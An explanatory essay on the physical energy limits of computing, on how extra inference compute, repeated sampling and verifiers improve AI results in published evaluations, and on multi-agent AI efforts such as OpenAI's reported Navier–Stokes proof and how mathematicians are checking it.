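Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. A chip loses energy when it switches transistors, when it charges the wires between them, and when current leaks through transistors that should be off. For switching, they put the minimum energy at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor switch, with 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. These figures imply a limit between about 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations per joule. With wire and leakage losses included, their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten.

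If chips kept improving at the recent rate of 1.34 times a year, they would reach that ceiling in about 18 years, or the early 2040s. The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take only 16 values. That can be enough for a neural network, but many physical simulations use 64-bit numbers. The circuitry for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 64-bit multiplication needs about 256 times as much as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling for such simulations would be far lower.

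Landauer's principle sets a more basic limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.) Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output alone doesn't show which pair it received.

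| Power supply | 4-bit operations per second at the CMOS ceiling | Bits erased per second at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 GW power station | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| The Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

The columns count different things, because one operation usually erases many bits. Storing bits reliably also takes 10 to 100 times more energy than the minimum, so a working machine that erases bits would fall well short of the last column.

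With chips 200 times as efficient as those in the original Colossus, a cluster a thousand times as powerful would need only 1.5 GW. A cluster a million times as powerful would need 1,500 GW, a little under half of the world's electricity. A cluster a trillion times as powerful would need 1.5 × 10¹⁸ watts, about nine times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nobody could run that machine on this planet, though it would use less than a hundred-millionth of the Sun's output.

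A machine near Landauer's limit could do much better. The original Colossus performed up to 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. If each operation erased only 16 bits, a machine at the limit would need about 9,000 GW to perform a trillion times as many, which is two to three times the world's electricity use. No known design comes close to that efficiency, but the limit doesn't rule it out.

Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that never erases anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, in which each step's inputs can be worked out from its outputs. In principle, such a machine could use far less energy per operation, but its algorithms generally need extra memory, extra time or both. Today's chips would also need a substantial redesign to recover the energy in each signal instead of letting it turn into heat.

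## What longer thinking buys

Bigger data centres help a reasoner only if it can use the extra compute to reach better answers. The simplest test is to give one AI system more time on a problem, or more attempts at it, and measure how much its results improve. If they keep improving, a million times the compute is useful even with today's methods, but if they level off after a few hours, a reasoner with vast compute would have to find another way to use it.

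### Thinking on, revising and starting again

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so it has to spread a harder problem over many tokens. It writes down intermediate results and uses them later, as people do when they work out long division on paper.

*Think Fast* (2026) estimated the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. This horizon doubled every 373 days, compared with every 182 days in METR's estimate for agents that can reason at length and use tools. Over two years, the slower rate gives about a fourfold gain and the faster one a sixteenfold gain. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to what reasoning and tools add.

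A model can also finish an answer, look for faults and rewrite it. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested this on competitive programming problems. The model either checked and revised a single solution up to 16 times, or wrote up to 16 separate solutions and picked the one that scored best in its own checks. Revision did better at every token budget, though the separate solutions took less time because the model could write them all at once. Gains from revision eventually levelled off, but running 16 revision processes side by side, with up to 7.6 million tokens per problem, improved results further.

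At some point, starting again becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* looks for that point using the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one pool holds ten times as many independent attempts as another, the larger pool is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt, so each tenfold increase in independent attempts adds exactly 400 points. At small budgets, several of the four agent systems gained more than that by continuing. By the largest budgets, all four gained less on average, so a second independent run would have helped more than a longer first one.

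### How many tries an answer takes

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is small, a 50% chance of success takes about 0.69/p tries. If p is 1 in 10,000, a 50% chance takes about 6,900 tries and a 99% chance takes about 46,000.

Blind guessing soon becomes impractical. A trillion random guesses have only about a 60% chance of including one particular combination of 40 yes-or-no choices, so repeated sampling needs a model whose guesses are far better than chance.

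Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, so the average p can be misleading. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving one problem and no chance of solving another. The average is 10%, for which the formula gives a 65% success rate after ten tries. The actual success rate across the two problems is about 45%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many tries the model gets.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how problems vary in difficulty. Their formula implies that when the number of tries, k, is large, the share of problems still unsolved falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ, where a is small if many of the problems are very hard. If a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries halves the unsolved share. A thousand times as many tries would cut it to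 an eighth, and a trillion times as many to about one four-thousandth. But this curve assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved, so it can't reveal problems that no amount of sampling will solve. Roberts and colleagues also fitted it to small models doing fairly simple tasks.

More sampling can partly replace more training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer who uses ten times less training compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to get the same performance. At that rate, a trillion times more inference compute would improve performance as much as about 400 million times more training compute. The rate can't hold that far, though, because MIRI also finds that for models from every period it examined, performance levels off beyond some number of tokens.

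### Picking out the right answer

When p is 1 in 10,000, a reasoner that makes 6,900 tries will probably have one right answer or none, along with thousands of wrong ones. A right answer is useful only if the reasoner can recognise it.

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the right answer will sometimes win a vote among ten samples but almost never a vote among ten thousand.

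Another AI model can judge the answers, but Hariri and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge happens to favour, so results can get worse as the number of samples grows. Judging can also require a lot of compute. Some methods compare every pair of answers, which means about half a trillion comparisons for a million answers.

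A verifier helps far more, as long as its error rate is well below p, the chance that a sampled answer is right. When p is 1 in 10,000, a verifier that passes one wrong answer in 1,000 lets through about ten wrong answers for every right one. If it passes only one wrong answer in a million, 99% of the answers it passes are right. So harder problems require a stricter verifier as well as more samples.

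Mathematics has some of the strictest verifiers, such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects formally written proofs. In a report on ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Reasoners rarely have a check this good outside mathematics and software.

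### What happened when testers raised the limits

AI tests usually limit how many tokens a model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised those limits for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every test. Six, three successive models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, took the five benchmarks in the table below.

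Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary and continued.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit → raised limit | Gain, in percentage points | One long run | Ten short runs, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
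| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

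The gains in the third column varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means each model solved about 1.4 more problems on average. The cybersecurity results were clearer. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

On many other tasks, runs ended before the models had used up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. A larger token budget wouldn't have helped those runs, because the models had stopped producing new answers.

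Feedback helped models keep improving on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. A scientist working on an open problem gets this kind of feedback only if an experiment or a proof checker can test the answer.

The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. So the table mostly shows how often models found a right answer, and is weaker evidence of how often they could pick it out.

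### Checking the headline figures

Press coverage of the study used figures from AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability*, which reports the same research and some unpublished work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* repeated the figures accurately, but some of them need explaining.

According to the post, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. An earlier AISI post, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives the same figure and attributes it to raising the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. That would be about six tasks in a set of 71. At the higher limit, the average run cost only about $10.

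AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This fits the small gains in the table, because testers already allow these benchmarks more than 7 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that. For Humanity's Last Exam, AISI reports about 22%. This could be a relative gain, since a rise from 34.2% to the table's 41.7% would be a 22% increase. It can't be an average gain in percentage points, because McFadyen and colleagues found only 11.9 points over a wider range.

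On medical questions, making runs longer eventually stopped improving the answers, but ten short runs did far better than one long one. The ten-run figure assumes that somebody can recognise the best answer, but on HealthBench the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Newer models benefit more from long runs. AISI estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cyber tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 4 hours. But newer models gained less from several separate attempts. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

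AISI found in an earlier post that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why this average is a poor guide to any single task. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success rises over a fairly narrow range of token limits. The average rises steadily because that range differs from task to task. A reasoner working on one hard problem might gain nothing from the first hundredfold increase in compute and then solve it with the next.

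### A century of expert work

AISI also compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. In AISI's summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

An hour is 60 minutes and a working week is about 40 hours, so each thousandfold increase in tokens would allow tasks 40 to 60 times longer. But AISI says in the same footnote that tokens grow as human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, while the round numbers imply a power of 1.7 to 1.9.

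The difference becomes enormous over long periods. A century of expert work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 200,000 hours. The table is based on a million tokens for each hour of work and a price of 50 cents per million tokens, close to the median in early 2026.

| Relationship between tokens and human time | What 1,000 times the tokens buys | Tokens for a century of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.7 | Tasks 19,000 times longer | 5 billion | $2,600 |
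| Power of 1.0 | Tasks 1,000 times longer | 200 billion | $100,000 |
| AISI's round numbers, from an hour to a week | Tasks 40 times longer | 8 × 10¹⁵ | $4 billion |

AISI's longest examples don't show which row is best. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A power of 1.0 predicts 20 million tokens and the round numbers predict about 270 million, so the result fits the lower figure better. In another test, a model used up to a billion tokens on programming that would take a person weeks. If that means 100 hours, a power of 1.0 predicts 100 million tokens and the round numbers predict more than 5 billion.

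A government or a large company could afford any of the three costs. But these figures don't show that $100,000 would buy a century of research today, because AISI's comparison includes only tasks that at least one model solved, and it combines results from many models. It shows roughly what success costs when success is possible, but can't show that a given model would succeed at a longer task with more tokens.

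Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that the tokens a model needs will at first grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, until each further gain takes much more compute. Beyond that point, it suggests, eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can do where answers are easy to check. At that rate, a thousand times the compute would allow tasks 10 times longer, and a trillion times would allow tasks 10,000 times longer. These numbers are guesses, but METR (2026) likewise assumes that agents' results level off sooner than people's on most current tasks. In AISI's more encouraging example, a model needed 20 times the tokens to go from 40-minute tasks to 4-hour tasks, which are 6 times longer. At that rate, a thousand times the tokens would allow tasks about 60 times longer.

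The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that looks regular for tasks of up to a few days might bend again before it reaches tasks that would take a century.

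It also matters whether the work can be split up. If a century-long project splits into 5,000 separate one-week tasks, the total is about 5 × 10¹² tokens by AISI's round numbers, over a thousand times less than the table's figure for one continuous task. If it can't be split, the reasoner has to wait, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 63 years to write 200 billion tokens. The real wait would be shorter, because AISI's totals also include text the model reads.

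Most of AISI's tasks also let a model run something and see whether it works. But a century of research in biology would include long stretches when nobody could tell the reasoner whether its approach was right.

### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

Tests with known answers can't show directly whether longer thinking produces discoveries. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help.

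Five AI models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

If Astra had the same 3% chance of solving every problem, 24 attempts would give it a better than even chance on each one, for about $7,200 per problem. But the problems surely differ in difficulty. Two may have been much easier for Astra than the rest, and its chance on many others may be close to zero. We can't tell from a single attempt at each.

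According to Epoch AI, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Those 17 must include at least 15 that Astra had missed in the benchmark a couple of months earlier. The count doesn't show how much more compute Astra would have needed, since it includes solutions found without AI.

The 3% probably understates what Astra can do in mathematics, because the model also has to translate any proof it finds into Lean, which Epoch AI says adds to the difficulty. But impressive announcements from AI companies may overstate what their models can do. The companies have disclosed little about how they got their results, and ten solutions from ten attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten from 652.

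### Thinking longer or finding something out

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, argue that longer reasoning and repeated sampling are both limited because every new token comes from the same model and the same question. A model that runs a program, measures a page or searches the web gets information from outside, and can use it to write an answer it would never have produced on its own.

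They tested this on 15 hard programming tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Reasoning alone levelled off, and repeated sampling levelled off at 13 tasks. A perfect verifier picked the best sample, but the model never wrote a correct program for the other two tasks. When the model could see which tests its program failed and then revise it, it solved all 15 tasks in each of three repetitions. Typically, its first program got an unusual case wrong, the failed test showed the expected result, and the model rewrote the faulty part.

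The tool must be able to detect the fault. Checking only the form of the code, without running it, gave no benefit. In a separate set of 15 figures, an AI judge rated 14 perfect from screenshots, but direct measurement of the layout found only 3 without defects. Feedback from such measurements removed 40–74% of the defects in figures, slides, web pages and animations. When the AI judge gave the feedback instead, slide layouts got worse. Feedback made no significant difference to video editing, and research reports had almost no room to improve because 98% of their facts were already correct.

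The programming result is a little less impressive than a perfect score suggests. The model got feedback from the same tests that Li and Shi used to score it, so its programs could pass all of those tests and still fail on others. In addition, most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, though they found the same pattern in three model families.

Li and Shi's theoretical argument proves less than it seems to, because it relies on the data processing inequality, which limits information rather than the quality of answers. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, and the axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that can be proved from them, yet finding the move or the proof can take an enormous amount of calculation. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation and base their case on the experiments.

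Some of their external tools also only calculate. A reasoner with enough compute can run its own programs and check its own proofs as often as it needs to. The tests were different because people had written the expected results into them, so the model could learn from them what the program was supposed to do. For a new theory of nature, the expected results have to come from measurements.

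## What thousands of agents working at once buy

The easiest way to use far more compute on one problem is to run more copies of the same model and have them work together. In September 2026, OpenAI did this with about 10,000 agents and announced that the agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have since learned a lot about the proof, but nobody knows whether finding it required that many agents.

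### Can a fluid's speed become infinite?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, at every point of the fluid, and treat the fluid as a continuous material with no molecules. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, in units where density and viscosity are both 1, they are:

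∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The term Δu describes viscosity, or internal friction, which spreads the motion out again.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or a blowup. A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

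The official Navier–Stokes problem has four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth if there is no outside force. Under C and D, some smooth outside force can make a flow blow up. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents proved C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force, which this proof leaves open.

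The agents' solution is a vortex that gets thinner and spins faster. The formulas that Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give for it show how the speed can become infinite while the energy doesn't. Each time the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 100, the core of the vortex becomes about 10 times narrower and 10 times shorter, and the fluid in it moves about 10 times faster. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared. The volume falls by a factor of 1,000 and the square of the speed rises by a factor of 100, so the core has about a tenth of the energy it had before. (The true exponents differ slightly from these, and the core thins a little faster than it shortens.)

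The rules require a smooth force, since it would be easy to get an infinite speed by pushing infinitely hard. The shrinking vortex alone doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves a mismatch in the equations that grows without limit. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), Lei and Ren explain how the proof cancels the mismatch with small, rapidly oscillating pulses. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it transports doesn't, because it depends on the velocity squared. The vortex first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. The pulses introduce smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce. After infinitely many rounds, only a smooth force remains.

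### The run

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it didn't have to guess in advance which were true.

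It also tried easier problems, including the same blowup question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The agents found their proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

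| | Navier–Stokes effort | Average for each of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million, or about 10 million words |
| Messages sent | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Cost of output at GPT-6 Astra's public price | $6.5 million | $650 |

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens on average for every message they sent, so they did most of their work separately. A single agent writing at the same speed would need about a century to produce 130 billion tokens. That estimate assumes all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, which they may not have. If the Euler run began when the whole effort did, OpenAI moved the extra agents across with only about 38 hours left.

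The $6.5 million in the table is an estimate based on Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, Willison (2026) calculated in the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million. The estimate leaves out the text the agents read, and OpenAI used a stronger model that has no public price. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI paid only about $1 million for the computing. The $6.5 million estimate is more than 20,000 times the $300 per problem that the models had in the test on Erdős's open questions.

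### What the people did

The agents did the mathematics, but people made several choices that probably mattered a lot. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the best prospect, and moved agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. OpenAI also switched the agents partway through to a version of the model with more training.

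A superintelligent reasoner could presumably make these choices itself, and with much more compute some of them would matter less. OpenAI used 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens on Euler and other problems, partly because it didn't know which problem its agents would solve. With a thousand times the compute, it could have kept large groups of agents on all of them.

The rumour also helped, even though it was wrong. Willison compares it to computer security, where just hearing that a program has a flaw can lead someone to set agents looking for it. In science, a reasoner often won't have a hint that an answer is within reach.

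The agents also built on other people's mathematics. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under a rough force. They stacked infinitely many layers of flow that together produced a singularity, though no single layer would. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize problem doesn't allow.

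When OpenAI's effort began, two other mathematicians had already closed this gap for Euler but had not made their result public. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on the approach, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they found an Euler blowup with a smooth force. A week later they had a proof checked in Lean, and they published it the night before OpenAI's announcement.

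Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took up the problem because of the pair's work, and whether the drafts they had put into Codex helped train its model. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work before it was public. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first.

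On the day of the announcement, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Euler proof was totally different from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Lei and Ren's later comparison suggests that the similarity is fairly general. The earlier proofs amplify finer and finer layers of flow, while OpenAI's uses pulses to supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. The comparison doesn't show whether the pair's drafts were in the training data, which only OpenAI can check. If they were, the agents discovered less for themselves than the announcement suggests.

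### Who has checked the proof

Even when a proof passes Lean, people have to check that its formal statement expresses the right problem and that the Lean file and the written paper contain the same argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the two arguments for Navier–Stokes don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution and the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. That explanation would be harmless, but it would also mean that the Lean check doesn't verify the 166-page paper that mathematicians have been reading.

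The best evidence for the paper comes from Lei and Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai, who rewrote the whole construction to make it easier to follow. Their version is about 280 pages long and came in two parts, in September and November. They claim no original mathematics, though they simplified some steps and found a clearer way to explain the core of the vortex. They call OpenAI's work a major advance. Two specialists rewriting an argument in this much detail would have had plenty of chances to find a fatal mistake.

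Other mathematicians have started to explore how far the result extends. Lei and Ren's *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) considers flows that share key properties with OpenAI's vortex, but under an analytic force. An analytic force is more constrained than a smooth one, because its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. They report that these flows stay smooth near the point where a singularity would form. So this kind of blowup depends on the extra freedom that a smooth force allows.

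The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but this isn't formal acceptance. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the institute's rules require a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet and then survive at least two years of scrutiny. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The theorem is very likely true, but mathematicians will take a while to treat it like any other theorem.

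### Proofs that nobody fully understands

Since then, AI companies and mathematicians have announced results that people find even harder to read. In October, OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that the equations of Yang–Mills theory have a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI approved the result on 10 November. They checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

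On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says Lean specialists have certified the proof, but the first article says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that its formal statement matches the hypothesis. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a claimed 79-page proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. That would answer the version of the problem most people care about, but the proof depends on an unreleased numerical certificate, and no outsider has checked it.

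This kind of verifier is extremely valuable to a reasoner with vast compute, because how much people have to check depends mainly on the length of the statement, which may be a page, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. A reasoner could write a billion-line proof and people could still find out whether it was right, though they might learn very little about why.

Lean also allows a large group of agents to be careless. If each of 10,000 agents had a 1% chance of wrongly believing it had found a proof, about 100 of them would report one. A human expert might need weeks to find the mistake in each, but Lean would reject all 100. OpenAI seems to have used Lean mainly at the end of the Navier–Stokes run, so until then the agents had to judge one another's ideas without it.

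### Would 1,000 agents have been enough?

Noam Brown gave the use of many agents less than a tenth of the credit, and said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 of them. Understanding AI reports that he thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hasn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

We can get a rough idea of how smaller groups would have done from Ord's estimate that the parallelization exponent, λ, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. If that range also applied to this stronger model, smaller groups would have taken longer but used fewer tokens in total. The costs below again use Astra's public price.

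| Agents | Time if λ = 0.5 | Cost | Time if λ = 0.7 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | $6.5 million | 88 hours | $6.5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 days | $2.1 million | 18 days | $3.3 million |
| 100 | 37 days | $650,000 | 92 days | $1.6 million |
| 1 | 1 year | $65,000 | 6.3 years | $410,000 |

On these figures, OpenAI paid roughly two to three times as much as it would have with 1,000 agents, and got the proof one or two weeks sooner. That was worth it to OpenAI because it thought a competitor was ahead, but two weeks makes no difference to science when the problem had been open since the 1930s.

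The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes a single agent would keep making progress for years. It might instead get stuck on a bad idea and never recover.

A thousand times the compute could run 10 million agents. If λ stayed at 0.7, they would finish in about 42 minutes. At the original run's average speed, each agent would write only about 100,000 tokens in that time, which may be too few for a long argument in which each step depends on the last. So the formula probably fails well before 10 million agents.

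Other recent results used far fewer agents. The Euler blowup took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Another result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the zeros, and in August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude started with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,000 times as many tokens. At Astra's price, Claude's 31 million would cost about $1,600.

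These results involved different problems and different models, so they don't show how many agents Navier–Stokes needed. But they fit Brown's claim that the model mattered more than the size of the group. If success depended mainly on having 10,000 agents, it would be surprising for 60 or 100 to do so well on problems that had also defeated experts for years.

Some problems seem to have had a known approach but too few people able to carry it out. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Witten knows of no such approach to the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". A reasoner with a million agents could finish many programmes like Balaban's, but it would still need a person or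 one of the agents to come up with the idea that starts a new one.

### Teams tested against single agents

A fair test would give the same model the same problem with different numbers of agents, and let the smaller groups run for longer. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to 10 gave the biggest improvement, and that gains beyond 10 were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

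Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, published a more favourable result for teams on 17 September. They compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams still scored higher on some benchmarks, and there was one task that only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. Understanding AI cautions that this comes from a limited set of examples.

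A small team of agents could well solve problems that a single agent can't, while a huge team would mostly solve them sooner. This would reconcile the two results, which seem to disagree about whether extra agents bring new abilities or only speed. The Microsoft and Berkeley researchers found that a team had an advantage over one agent, and Anthropic also found its largest gain in going from one agent to a team. Anthropic's evidence that extra agents mostly save time comes from comparing 10 or 30 agents with 100.

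This has a plausible explanation. In AISI's tests, most unsuccessful runs on several benchmarks ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A second agent with a fresh start might try something else, and a tenth might notice a mistake that the first nine missed. The hundredth is likely to repeat what another agent has already tried, especially if they are all copies of one model. OpenAI may have been trying to delay this repetition when it kept its groups apart at first and encouraged them to explore different approaches.

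Faster work can still lead to greater ability if it improves the next model. Brown doesn't expect large groups of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

### Many problems at once

When extra agents stop helping with one problem, a reasoner can assign them to another. Work on one problem doesn't interfere with work on an unrelated one, so this use of agents comes closest to linear returns. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents, enough to run between 3,300 and 17,000 groups as large as the Navier–Stokes one at the same time.

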